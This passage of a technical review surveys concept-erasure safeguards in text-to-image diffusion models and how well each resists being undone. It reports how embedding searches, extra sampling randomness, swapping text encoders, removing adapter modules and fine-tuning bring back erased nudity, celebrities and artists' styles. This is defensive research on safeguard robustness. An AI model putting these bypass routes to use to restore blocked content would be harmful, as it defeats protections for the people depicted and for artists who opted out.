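UCE did less well on nudity because, like ESD-x, it edits only the text pathway. It cut the number of I2P pictures with nudity by 49%, while ESD-u cut it by 64%. The earlier ESD paper, which shares three authors with the UCE paper, reported an 83% cut for ESD-u on the same prompts (from 796 pictures to 134). These percentages vary too much, even within one group, to support fine comparisons.

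### Which file holds the edit

ESD and UCE change the denoiser, and the developer ships the result as one file. Nobody can separate the erasure from the rest of the weights without the original for comparison. Other methods also change weights, but in a part that users can replace.

Some erasure methods edit the text encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, by Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), trains only the encoder's first block, so that the encoder's final output for the concept points in a random direction or towards a substitute. The edited encoder also works in Flux, a newer model, without further training. Lee and colleagues present this as an advantage and call their method a "reusable safety patch". But the same modularity lets a user run the denoiser, which the method leaves unchanged, with an unedited encoder.

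The text encoder may be the best place to erase a concept if the goal is to resist unusual prompts, but in a released model it is also one of the easiest parts to replace. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that the developers of AdvUnlearn, a descendant of ESD, tried erasing in various layers of the encoder and the denoiser and got the best robustness from the encoder. A hosted service can benefit from this because its users can't swap the encoder.

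Other methods keep the erasure in an adapter or a similar add-on. Receler, for example, attaches small "eraser" modules to the cross-attention layers. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can restore the original behaviour by removing these modules, yet its summary table marks Receler as permanent. This error shows how easily a change to the weights can be mistaken for a permanent one.

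Kumar and colleagues propose a method that avoids both weaknesses. They replace the layer that carries text information from the encoder into the denoiser with a trained substitute that redirects the unwanted concept's features to those of an empty prompt. A user can't delete this layer, because the model needs it, and swapping the text encoder doesn't help. They call this change "non-removable even under white-box access", meaning access to the weights. However, they test it on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose original weights are public, including the layer that the method replaces. They also test robustness only with adversarial prompts, which provide little evidence about whether the method withstands editing or retraining of the weights.

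### The claim that erasure can't be undone

The claim that concept erasure is permanent goes back to the ESD paper. In the abstract, Gandikota and colleagues write that ESD removes concepts permanently, "so it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and in the conclusion they add that this enables safe distribution of the weights. They are more careful elsewhere, calling ESD "difficult to circumvent" in the body of the paper and "not easy to circumvent" on the project page.

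The claim is correct if "circumvented" means switched off, because an ESD model has no safety scale to turn off and the concept stays erased even if a user replaces the sampling loop.

But the paper's evidence doesn't fully support its abstract. The experiments test what the model generates from ordinary prompts: I2P, artists' names, and phrases like "an image of a church". None of them tests whether a determined person with the weights and enough time could restore an erased concept. Later studies tested this with concept inversion and with refitting, and their results contradict the abstract's wording.

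### What erasure costs other pictures

A stronger erasure damages more of what the developer wanted to keep. Gandikota and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD-u at three strengths and then checked how well a classifier recognised ordinary objects in the models' pictures:

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Drop in accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

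Raising the strength from 1 to 10 reduces nudity by another nine points but lowers accuracy on objects such as golf balls and petrol pumps by 27 points, which is a poor trade-off for most uses.

An erased model can get worse at drawing objects and still score better than the base model on FID, the standard measure of general image quality. At a strength of 1, the FID score on everyday captions improved from 14.50 to 13.68 (lower is better). The researchers suggest that this may be because the reference photographs contain no nudity.

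Erasing a whole class of objects causes more problems. After ESD-u erased the French horn, accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. Some erasures reduced accuracy on other classes and still failed to remove their target. The classifier recognised a church in 73.8% of the base model's pictures and in 54.2% after the erasure, partly because ESD removed the crosses but left the buildings.

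UCE preserves image quality well until the list of erased concepts gets long. Erasing 100 artists hardly changed the FID score (15.09, against 14.49 for the base model), but erasing 500 worsened it to 72.40, and images no longer matched their captions well. A developer therefore can't honour opt-out requests from thousands of artists just by adding their names to the list.

Erasing a concept is most likely to disturb pictures of similar-looking concepts. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) compares methods for erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using baseline figures from an earlier study. MACE, an adapter method, suppressed Snoopy far better than SLD, a guidance method. But it disturbed other pictures more, with an FID of 118 for Mickey Mouse, against 48 for SLD, and 66 for a legislator, against 49. SPM, another adapter method, disturbed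 both less than SLD did and still suppressed Snoopy better. Whether putting a safeguard into the weights disturbs other pictures more or less than guidance therefore depends on the method.

### Transformers and few-step models

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux are transformers that process text and image together, so they have no separate cross-attention layers to edit. They also predict a velocity, the direction to move the noisy latents, instead of the noise.

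*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) called ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because of its sampler. This applies to ESD as published, but *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) and Ziv and Sharif's *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) adapt its loss by using velocities in place of noise predictions. UCE is harder to adapt because its edit moves to the layers where text first enters the transformer, and the model keeps updating the text information in every later layer.

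UCE erased objects from Flux but had no effect on artistic styles, going by the "unlearning accuracy" that Kumar and colleagues report. This is the share of pictures in which a classifier doesn't recognise the erased style or object. UCE scored 67% on styles, but unedited Flux would score about 68%, because the classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of its pictures. On objects, UCE scored 87%, while unedited Flux would score about 5%.

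Many current services and released models produce a picture in one to four steps. Developers make these few-step models by distillation, training a "student" model to imitate the output of a slower "teacher". Ziv and Sharif tested whether erasure survives distillation. They used 1,000 explicit prompts, made five pictures for each, and measured the share in which NudeNet detected nudity. They also tuned each older method for the best balance of safety and quality.

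| | SD 3.5 Large (28 steps) | SD 3.5 Turbo (4 steps) | FLUX Dev (50 steps) | FLUX SCFM (4 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

EraseAnything is an adapter method designed for the newer type of model. ESD did best in every column, even though it and UCE are the oldest methods in the table. However, the size of the improvement depends on the detector. Stable Diffusion's old safety checker flagged 54% of the pictures from SD 3.5 Large before ESD and 39% after, a much smaller improvement than the one measured with NudeNet.

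Ziv and Sharif conclude that erasure works markedly less well on few-step models. After erasure, the few-step students do produce nudity more often than their teachers in every pairing, which is what matters to a provider. But the students also start from higher rates, which accounts for part of the gap. ESD removed about as much of the nudity from FLUX Dev (78%) as from its student (74%), and UCE removed less from SD 3.5 Large (24%) than from Turbo (30%). EraseAnything clearly failed on Turbo, removing only 7%, and ESD was somewhat weaker there than on the teacher, at 53% against 66%.

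The most likely explanation involves guidance. A student such as Turbo learns to produce the guided prediction in a single pass, so its prompted prediction already includes the guidance scale. In the earlier example, a built-in scale of 3.5 would change the concept's prediction from 0.50 to 1.75, and ESD's target from −0.50 to −1.75. Ziv and Sharif found that this difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions is up to 3.9 times larger in Turbo than in its teacher. It also points in a rather different direction (a cosine similarity of 0.30, where 1 means the same direction). Turbo also reacts about twice as strongly to small changes in its weights. They call these findings a diagnosis, not a full causal account.

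The DICE paper found no sign that speed and erasure inherently conflict. Early in distillation, the weight changes that make a model faster were almost unrelated to those that erase nudity. DICE keeps ESD's loss but trains on latents spread evenly over all noise levels, and penalises the model for drifting from its earlier predictions. It also uses a term from EraseAnything that reduces attention to the concept's name. DICE cut the rate on Turbo from 32.3% to 3.2%, with a small loss of quality.

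A developer who releases a few-step model has to run and test the erasure on the student, since a result from the teacher doesn't carry over to it. DICE trains LoRA adapters on top of frozen weights, so the developer also has to merge the adapters into those weights before release.

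## Is an erased concept still in the model?

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested five weight-based erasures and two kinds of safety guidance under the same protocol. With the weights frozen, they searched for input embeddings that would bring a blocked concept back. If such an embedding exists, a model that no longer draws a church when someone types "church" may have lost only the link between the word and the picture.

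The test assumes a person who has the weights, some example pictures of the concept and a fair amount of computing power. It rules out changing the weights, because further training on enough example pictures would trivially restore the concept.

### What the search brought back

All seven safeguards ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each of ten everyday object classes, the researchers generated images from a prompt containing the object's name, then from the same prompt with the name replaced by the embedding they had found. They used an image classifier to check whether each image showed the object.

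| | Object recognised, prompted by name | Object recognised, after concept inversion |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 77.9% | – |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | under 0.1% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| SLD, medium | 23.0% | 79.5% |

When the prompt named the object, the erasure methods worked far better than safety guidance. After the search, the model often produced the object under every method, and did so slightly more often with SLD's medium setting than with no protection.

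Pham and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their search fully circumvents all seven methods. Over all seven, accuracy after the search is about 58%, well short of the base model's 77.9%. They report a rise from 13.68% to 68.8% "across all methods", but those averages cover only ESD, UCE, the negative prompt and SLD. Results also vary widely between objects. With ESD, the search recovered the parachute in 94% of pictures and the golf ball in 29%. With UCE, it recovered the French horn in 99% and the golf ball in 19%.

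Some of the resistance comes from general damage to the model. The search did poorly on three of the objects erased with Forget-Me-Not, and those models also drew unrelated things badly. Selective Amnesia held up best on nudity, where the average count of exposed body parts rose only from 2.5 to 5, but its model had also become worse at drawing unrelated things.

For the faces of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, a celebrity detector recognised the person in 0.4% of ESD's pictures before the search and 60.7% after it. For SLD, the share rose from 5.0% to 72.3%. It was 90.9% for the base model. For artistic styles, 50 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture matched an artist's real work. The average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.85, higher than the rating for the base model's own imitations.

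An erased model could imitate an artist better than the model it came from, probably because the search worked from examples of the artist's pictures, while the base model had only the artist's name. The search also produced more nudity than the base model did, with an average count of 171 exposed body parts, compared with about 100 for the base model and 26 after erasure or guidance. But this comparison with the base model isn't fair, because the researchers put the embedding they had found in front of every I2P prompt, and most of those prompts don't ask for nudity.

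### Recovering a concept or supplying it

The style result raises an objection to the whole method. If the search can add information from its example pictures, it might be supplying the concept itself, so success wouldn't show that the concept survived erasure.

Pham and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the search finds concepts that are already in the model. They first compared how well it worked on concepts that are well represented in Stable Diffusion's training data and on concepts that are probably absent from it. They then trained two small models from scratch on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one with a digit left out. In both experiments, the search worked much worse for concepts that the model had not learned. This is good evidence that most of what the search finds was already in the model. The search may still add something, so a recovery rate is better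 read as an upper limit on what survived.

Embeddings found by searching the erased model also worked on the original Stable Diffusion. For example, one found for Van Gogh's style made the original model generate images in that style. The embeddings could therefore already produce the concept before the edit, and the erasure did not block them. Pham and colleagues describe this as a kind of input filtering, in which the model stops responding to the concept's name but still responds to other inputs.

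The small matrix used earlier to explain UCE shows how this can happen. Before the edit, the matrix (5, 2) gave the concept's embedding (1, 0) the value 5. The edited matrix, (1, 5), gives the same embedding the value 1, but it gives 5 for other embeddings, such as (1, 0.8), because 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5. UCE doesn't change the later layers, so they still turn a 5 into a picture of the concept. In a real model, one embedding has to reproduce the original values in many layers at once, so the match is usually only approximate.

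### Why SLD came out as the hardest to circumvent

Pham and colleagues call SLD the hardest of the seven methods to circumvent. Readers could take this to mean that guidance-based safety is sturdier than erasure, but the claim seems to contradict the table, where SLD has the highest accuracy after the search.

The table covers only SLD's medium setting, while the remark is about its stronger settings and the work they required. The standard search failed against both the negative prompt and SLD, so the researchers wrote a version tailored to each. The tailored search overcame SLD's weak and medium settings, and its strong setting in most cases. The maximum setting resisted best, but it can completely change what the picture shows.

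The researchers left the guidance on in all of these tests. Someone who has the weights has no reason to do that, because setting the safety scale to zero is much less work than searching for an embedding. SLD therefore has some resistance to odd inputs but none to removal. ESD has no setting that turns it off, but the standard search defeated it.

SLD's resistance to odd inputs matters to a hosted service, where users can't switch the guidance off. But those users can normally only type words. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) is closer to their situation, since it scores models on attack prompts. For sexual and other unsafe content, the results were:

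| | Ordinary prompts: unwanted content | Attack prompts: unwanted content | Related harmless concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 65% | 80% | 59% |
| SLD | 34% | 50% | 53% |
| ESD | 34% | 48% | 13% |
| UCE | 60% | 78% | 55% |

SLD and ESD suppressed about the same amount under both kinds of prompt, but ESD did far more damage to neighbouring concepts. On prompts in other languages, SLD cut the share of unwanted content from 32% to 8%, while ESD cut it to 16%. UCE barely worked on this content. If users can't turn the safeguard off, these results give no reason to think that changing the weights is safer than guidance.

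### Avoidance and destruction

In an appendix, Pham and colleagues explain the weakness of erasure in terms of probability. Write P(x | y) for the probability that the model makes picture x when given input y. The overall probability of the picture is then a weighted sum over all inputs:

P(x) = Σ P(x | y) · P(y)

Erasure lowers P(x | y), the probability that the model generates an image x of the concept from input y, for only a few inputs, mainly the concept's name and phrases close to it. The probability can stay as high as before for every other input. It would be better to lower P(x), the sum of these probabilities over all inputs, weighted by how likely each input is, but nobody can compute that sum for a real model.

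*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two things an erasure might have done. In avoidance, the prompt now leads to a different image, but the model can still produce the concept. In destruction, the model has become unlikely to produce the concept even without a prompt.

The study's full term for the first is "guidance-based avoidance". It describes models whose weights a developer has edited in a way that changes the direction in which a prompt pushes the picture, and it is unrelated to guidance-based safety. All seven methods in the study edit the model's weights.

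The tests also covered four erasers besides the two versions of ESD and UCE. RECE repeats UCE's edit against embeddings that still bring the concept back. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at denoising pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to produce the concept, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. STEREO searches for embeddings that defeat the erasure, then erases the concept again with those embeddings included.

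The researchers erased ten objects and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and generated over 100,000 pictures. To bring each concept back, they searched for embeddings, as Pham and colleagues had done, and for odd wording that someone could type. Another probe used the concept's plain name but added randomness during sampling, so that sampling could deviate further from its usual path. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept under each probe. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that had not been erased.

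| | Embedding search | Wording search | Extra randomness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

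UCE and both versions of ESD appear to work by avoidance. The extra-randomness probe is the strongest evidence for this because it involves no search that could have introduced the concept. These three erasures hold almost perfectly with the default scheduler, which adds no randomness, but even with ordinary schedulers that add a little, the concept came back in 13% to 21% of pictures. A downstream developer who changes the scheduler for an unrelated reason could therefore weaken the erasure without noticing.

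Gradient ascent and STEREO come closest to destroying the concept. Lu and colleagues also increased the strength of an erasure in stages and looked at what the model generated in place of the concept. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images changed gradually to something similar to the concept. With ESD, they switched more abruptly to a wide variety of other images, much as if the prompt had been empty.

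Some erasure methods resist some attacks better than others. Against RECE, the wording search succeeds in only 7.2% of pictures, but the embedding search still succeeds in 58.2%. Task vectors do well against the embedding search but less well against extra randomness.

The percentages also depend on who runs the search. Pham and colleagues recovered objects erased with ESD-u in 60% of pictures, while Lu and colleagues recovered concepts erased with the same method in 32%, even though the two papers share three authors and nine of the ten object classes. A developer who reports that a new eraser survives concept inversion may have run a weaker search.

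### Tests where the picture itself gives a hint

Lu and colleagues also tested erased models by giving them part of a picture. In one test, the base model ran the first tenth of the sampling steps and the erased model ran the rest. The concept appeared in 42.7% of pictures from UCE, 37.8% from ESD-x and 36.5% from RECE, compared with 3.2% from STEREO and 1.1% from gradient ascent. The early steps settle the composition, so when the erased concept was a church, the base model had probably already placed a church-shaped mass in the picture, and UCE's model could still turn it into a church.

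In another test, the researchers masked the middle of a picture of the concept and asked the erased model to fill it in. Every eraser failed this test, including STEREO. The classifier recognised the concept in 63.8% of the pictures completed by STEREO's model, and the rates for the other methods ranged from 61.7% for gradient ascent to 69.1% for UCE and ESD-x.

This test deserves less weight than the others because its scores are too close together to distinguish methods that differ greatly on the others. The mask leaves the object's edges visible, so the classifier could probably recognise some of the objects no matter how badly the model filled the gap.

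A stronger attack on STEREO used a separate classifier to steer the picture towards the concept during sampling. With the classifier alone, the concept appeared in 5.8% of STEREO's pictures. Adding extra randomness raised this to 20.3%, about three times the rate of the embedding search. With the same combination, the rate was 75.6% for UCE and 4.1% for gradient ascent. Because the classifier had learned what the concept looks like, some of the recovered content may have come from the classifier rather than the erased model.

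### What robustness costs

The embedding search succeeds in 71.2% of pictures with UCE and 6.3% with STEREO, but STEREO's accuracy on unrelated concepts is only 52.8%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. Across the seven methods, those that resist the search better nearly always do more harm to other pictures (the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.93). Seven methods on one old model aren't enough to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because concepts share weights. A change large enough to make churches unlikely under any input will also affect towers and town halls.

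Task vectors resist the embedding search as well as STEREO does and keep accuracy on unrelated concepts higher, at 60.4%, but they protect somewhat less against the other probes.

STEREO is one of the erasers that use adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it to resist the attack. *STEREO*, the paper that introduced the method, criticises earlier erasers of this kind for losing image quality, remaining vulnerable to embedding searches, or both. It says their search for blind spots among the embeddings is not thorough enough, so STEREO first uses adversarial training to find those blind spots, then performs the final erasure. The figures from Lu and colleagues support the claim that STEREO resists embedding searches, but it still loses image quality.

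*SuMa* (2025) divides erasers into a first generation that removes concepts from ordinary outputs and a second that is also meant to withstand attacks. Many of the second generation withstand only searches for wording. According to *SuMa*, just a few, including STEREO, DUO and SuMa itself, also withstand searches for embeddings. A search for wording can use only existing tokens, so it has far fewer possibilities to try. RECE's two scores, 7.2% and 58.2%, illustrate the difference. Blocking odd wording may be enough for a hosted service, but it protects a released model against only the weaker attack.

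### Audits that don't go through the text

Even a perfect defence of the text input would leave other ways to recover an erased concept. For example, someone who runs the model can choose the noise that sampling starts from. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) examined nine erasure methods and six concepts, and found starting noise from which the models produced high-quality pictures of the erased concepts. By the usual measure of likelihood, this noise was as likely as the noise behind ordinary pictures.

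This finding is better evidence about what the model can still represent than about what users will see. Any particular starting noise is extremely unlikely to come up by chance, and one that produces the concept can be typical of random noise even if very few others produce it. The search also starts from a picture of the concept, so the person running it already has the image that the model reproduces.

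*M-ErasureBench* (2026) tests concept erasure against ordinary text prompts, learned embeddings, and noisy latents taken from existing pictures. Erasure was reliable for basic prompts. For some methods, however, the concept came back in over 90% of cases when the prompt was empty and the latents were computed using the erased model itself. The paper also tests a defence that finds the part of the picture linked to the concept and overwrites it with noise during sampling. This can protect only a hosted service, because people who run the model themselves can remove the step from the sampling loop.

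In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied the denoiser's internal activity using sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that respond to a concept in the base model but respond more weakly after erasure. They then added the base model's response back while the erased model was generating, without changing the prompt or the weights.

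They tried this on six erasure methods and 13 concepts. Averaged over four objects (a cat, a bicycle, a truck and a fire hydrant), a detector found the object in about 85% of pictures with ESD-x, 83% with UCE and 52% with ESD-u. Using a different probe, Lu and colleagues had also found ESD-u harder to circumvent than ESD-x or UCE. Both results suggest that an edit confined to the cross-attention layers leaves more of the concept recoverable. Nudity came back in 48% to 77% of pictures, depending on the erasure method.

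Most painting styles and copyrighted characters showed little recovery. Monet's style never returned with any of the six erasers, and Pikachu appeared in at most 25% of pictures. The exceptions included Seurat's style, which returned in 94% of pictures with ESD-x. Failing to recover a concept such as Monet's style with this particular intervention doesn't show that the model no longer contains it.

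Random features of matched strength brought a concept back at a rate of 14% or less in every case except the bicycle erased with SDErasure, where the rate was 44%. Disturbing the model therefore doesn't fully explain the effect. But the reported rates are biased upward, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and reported the one with better test results. The detector also counted some pictures that contained only a texture or a part of the object.

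The features carry information from the base model, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the erased model may be using them to build the concept. Developers can use the audit to detect a shallow erasure, but it helps attackers little, since anyone able to run it already has the base model.

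## How easily does further training bring an erased concept back?

People often train released models further, which tests on frozen weights don't cover. Some do this to recover an erased concept, but downstream developers who fine-tune the model on other material don't want the concept back and may not know the model ever had it.

### Training on other pictures

Erased concepts can also return when a developer fine-tunes a model on images that don't contain them. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) named this concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. They used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each resulting model on such images.

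The experiments covered four erasure tasks: 100 celebrities; the film character Iron Man; cars, ships and birds; and self-harm, hate, violence and harassment. The last task used I2P prompts that were especially likely to produce such content. The table gives the share of pictures, before and after fine-tuning, in which an automatic classifier or a vision-language model found the erased concept.

| | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
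|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
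| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

The first five methods train the model to forget, UCE rewrites weights by formula, and MACE does some of each. ESD's erasure of celebrities almost disappeared, while UCE's hardly changed. (SDD has no result for unsafe content because the erasure left the model unable to generate any images.)

In the celebrity task, the fine-tuning pictures showed other celebrities, which is about as close to the erased concept as pictures can be without containing it, although the abstract calls them "seemingly unrelated". The experiment therefore simulates a developer who fine-tunes on the same kind of subject, and it provides much weaker evidence about one who fine-tunes on product photographs.

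Suriyakumar and colleagues also describe the pattern as more uniform than it is. They report a large resurgence on every task for the five methods that rely on training, but for three of them Iron Man returned in only about a tenth of pictures. They report a modest resurgence on every task for MACE, but the objects it had erased appeared slightly less often after further training. SalUn had barely erased the objects or the unsafe content, so there was little to bring back.

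The same caution applies to UCE's result on unsafe content. About two-thirds of the erased model's pictures were already unsafe before fine-tuning, so the erasure was stable but had removed little unsafe content.

After fine-tuning, some models produced an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car when the prompt asked for an airplane. This happened on at least one object task with ESD, SDD, MACE and UCE, but apparently not with the other three. A developer who tests only prompts that name the erased concept would miss it.

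Erasing more concepts made resurgence much worse for ESD but had no noticeable effect on resurgence for the other six methods. Keeping fine-tuning short offers little protection, since 20 training steps were enough to cause some resurgence after MACE had erased ten celebrities.

### Why UCE held

UCE was surprisingly stable, given that it did worst in Lu and colleagues' embedding search. An erasure can therefore survive ordinary fine-tuning even when it leaves most of the concept in the model.

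Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasures withstand further training because the method maps a name directly to something broader, such as "a person", by changing only the cross-attention weights. They found no resurgence when they trained a LoRA adapter on a UCE model. Training all the weights brought back a little of the erased concept, and training only the cross-attention weights brought back about as much.

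The location of the edit can't be the whole explanation, since ESD also edits largely through cross-attention and lost almost all of its erasure in the main experiment. Having ESD train all the weights reduced resurgence only marginally. The direct mapping seems the more likely reason. If a celebrity's name already gives the same values as "a person", training on other people's faces does little to restore the difference. Nobody has tested this explanation separately.

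### A small push in a flat direction

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a much simpler model, in which a single matrix predicts the noise. Erasing a concept removes the matrix's response along certain directions. Fine-tuning then computes gradients, which determine how the weights change. If those gradients overlap with the erased directions, training starts to restore the response. The proof gives a minimum for the gradient along the erased directions, and another for the resulting change in the weights:

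gradient ≥ 2 · √(1 − α) · √γ

change ≥ 2 · √(1 − α) · √γ / [α · λ + (1 − α)]

Here α is the share of variance at a given sampling step that comes from the picture rather than from noise. γ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the fine-tuning gradients overlap with the erased directions, and λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along those directions. The denominator acts as a curvature, which is how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. Where the curvature is low, the best values can be far from the current weights even though the gradient is small.

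An invented example in two dimensions illustrates this. Suppose the erased concept lies along one direction and the new training material mostly along the other, and the gradient has length 1. A Newton-type step divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in that direction:

| | Gradient | Curvature | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased direction | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| New material | 0.995 | 1 | about 1.0 |

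Only a tenth of the gradient's length points along the erased direction, yet the weights move twice as far that way.

Ordinary training takes many small steps, so the effect builds up slowly. If each step moves the weights by a tenth of the current gradient, they have moved 0.19 along the erased direction after 20 steps, compared with 0.87 along the other. Movement along the erased direction becomes the larger of the two after about 140 steps. In this example, the damage to the erasure is limited after a short fine-tuning run but large after a long one. In real models a short run can do more damage, as it did with the celebrities erased by MACE.

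The paper concludes that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable, but its printed bounds don't establish this. In those bounds, γ is a smallest eigenvalue, so it reflects the fine-tuning direction least aligned with the erased concept. If fine-tuning spans more directions than the concept occupies, at least one of them misses the concept entirely, so γ is 0 and the bounds guarantee nothing. This is probably the case when fine-tuning on many varied pictures. The paper also leaves open whether the analysis extends beyond linear models. The theory helps explain why resurgence can happen, but it can't predict how much will occur in a particular model.

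### Photographs, other languages and X-rays

In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested accidental refitting more widely. They fine-tuned models on harmless everyday photographs, pictures with captions in other languages, artistic images and medical images. They did not choose any of this data for its closeness to the erased content. They then ran prompts for harmful content and gave each method a robustness score, where higher is better. The table shows the scores for seven of their eleven methods when all of the model's weights were trained.

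| | Everyday photographs | Other languages | Artistic images | Medical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.941 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.742 | 0.951 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.550 | 0.801 | 0.941 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.606 | 0.697 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.852 | 0.786 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.691 | 0.960 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.294 | 0.289 |

These scores are useful only for ranking the methods, because something is wrong with either the printed formula or the numbers. The formula is 1 / (1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the rise in harmful pictures, apparently in percentage points. A score of 0.5 should therefore mean no change, and SalUn's 0.726 on everyday photographs should mean a fall of about one point. But going by its safety score, only 0.2% of SalUn's pictures were harmful before fine-tuning, so the rate can't have fallen by one point unless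 the two scores come from different prompts. Alam and colleagues advise readers to look at the relative ranking when they use the overall benchmark score.

The ranking agrees with Suriyakumar and colleagues about UCE. RECE, which builds on UCE, did even better. The results also give the overlap theory some support, because nine of the eleven methods held up better after training on medical images than after training on artistic images, which are closer to nudity and violence.

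AdvUnlearn and STEREO did badly when fine-tuned on everyday photographs, although their developers designed both to withstand attacks that search for inputs without changing the model's weights. Training a model to resist such attacks doesn't seem to protect it against harmless fine-tuning, so a developer who chooses an erasure method for its robustness to prompts could end up with one of the most fragile under fine-tuning.

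The fine-tuning method also matters. With LoRA adapters instead of full training, STEREO's score on everyday photographs rose from 0.383 to 0.923 and ESD's from 0.684 to 0.950. UCE's fell from 0.942 to 0.819 and AdvUnlearn's from 0.159 to 0.087. Adapters therefore weaken most erasures less than full training does, but developers can't rely on them to preserve an erasure.

The order is the same on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer, UCE scored 0.850 after training on everyday data and ESD scored 0.559. After fine-tuning, eight of the eleven methods on the older type of model scored clearly lower on prompts written to defeat safeguards than on the main set of harmful prompts, while MACE and STEREO scored higher. ESD's score fell from 0.684 to 0.020, and UCE's from 0.942 to 0.384.

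A developer who looks only at ordinary pictures is unlikely to notice that an erased concept has returned. After fine-tuning, FID improved for all eleven methods, and pictures matched their prompts at least as well as before. The developer would have to repeat the safety tests to see the problem. This can also happen inside a hosted service. Alam and colleagues consider a provider that fine-tunes its own erased model for a customer.

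### Restoring a concept on purpose

Someone who has the model's weights and is determined to undo the erasure can train on pictures of the concept itself. This tests how much effort the erasure adds for that person, rather than whether it survives other people's ordinary fine-tuning.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, compared six erasures of Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained each model on pictures in that style and recorded the erasure rate, the share of pictures in which a classifier did not detect it. After 100 training steps, the results were:

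| | Erasure rate before | Erasure rate after |
|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 72.5% |
| ESD | 90% | 1.5% to 18.5% |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | 1.5% to 18.5% |
| SPM | 53.5% | 1.5% to 18.5% |
| UCE | 43.5% | 1.5% to 18.5% |
| CeFlune, their own method | 99% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives one range for the four methods in the middle.) UCE's final figure is low partly because its erasure was weak to begin with, and the classifier still detected the style in more than half of its pictures before any refitting. But UCE also lost at least 25 points, so its stability under harmless fine-tuning doesn't extend to training on the erased concept.

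Five attacks that leave the weights unchanged had a lower average success rate against CeFlune than against any of the other eight erasures tested, but refitting undid CeFlune completely. At least for this method and this style, resistance to those attacks is a poor guide to resistance to refitting.

The paper presents the reversal as partly a benefit, since it "may be useful when the requirement to erase a concept changes". For example, a developer might erase an artist's style during a dispute and want it back after agreeing a licence. That is a reasonable use for a provider who keeps control of the weights, but once a model is released, anyone else can also reverse the erasure with little work.

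### Why AdvUnlearn did well here

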